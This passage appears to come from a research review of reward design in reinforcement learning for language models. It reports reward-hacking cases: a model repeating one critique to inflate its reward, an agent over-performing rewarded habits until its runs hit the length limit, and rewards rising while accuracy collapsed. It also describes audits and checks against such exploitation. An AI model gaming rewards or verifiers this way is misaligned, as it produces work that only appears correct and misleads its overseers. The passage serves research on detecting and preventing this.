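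Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, come closest to separating the two effects in one study. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images. The last column counts a correct answer only if the reasoning leads to it.

| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correct answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
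| Plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a judge's score for the reasoning | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Plus the judge's ranking of correct attempts | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain came with consistent reasoning. Having a judge score the reasoning added 4.9 points to the last column, and having the same judge model rank the attempts added another 2.4. This suggests that checking the reasoning mattered more than how the judge's assessment was turned into a reward. The split is only approximate, because the ranking applied only to correct attempts, and that restriction could explain part of the 2.4-point gain.

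### How the new checks hold up over time

A new check can itself be exploited, and short runs may not show it. The flawed train verifier gave little sign of trouble for 250 steps. Mang and colleagues trained for only 200 steps with a fixed reward model, which gave full marks to some flawed solutions. Steps aren't directly comparable between experiments, but a run that short doesn't rule out later exploitation. The renaming verifier held up through 500 steps, about twice as long as the flawed one. Proof-of-Use tracks the agent's mix of tools over the course of training, but doesn't track how often the agent ignored their results.

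Other rewards for reasoning or behaviour have failed in longer training runs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. With extended training, the model repeated the same critique, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with extra reward for good working habits, such as inspecting its output. After update 30, that reward kept rising while the reward for finished work declined. The agent spent so long on these habits that 44.1% of its rollouts hit the length limit, compared with 0.3% when it was rewarded only for the result. Phasing out the extra reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

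Occasional checks against known answers can also help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) based the reward on an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, but giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record gives no advantage in detecting errors that the verifier accepts, so developers have to audit a sample of responses by other means. Some of this auditing can happen before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a verifier many deliberately varied outputs to find wrong ones it accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward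 wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.
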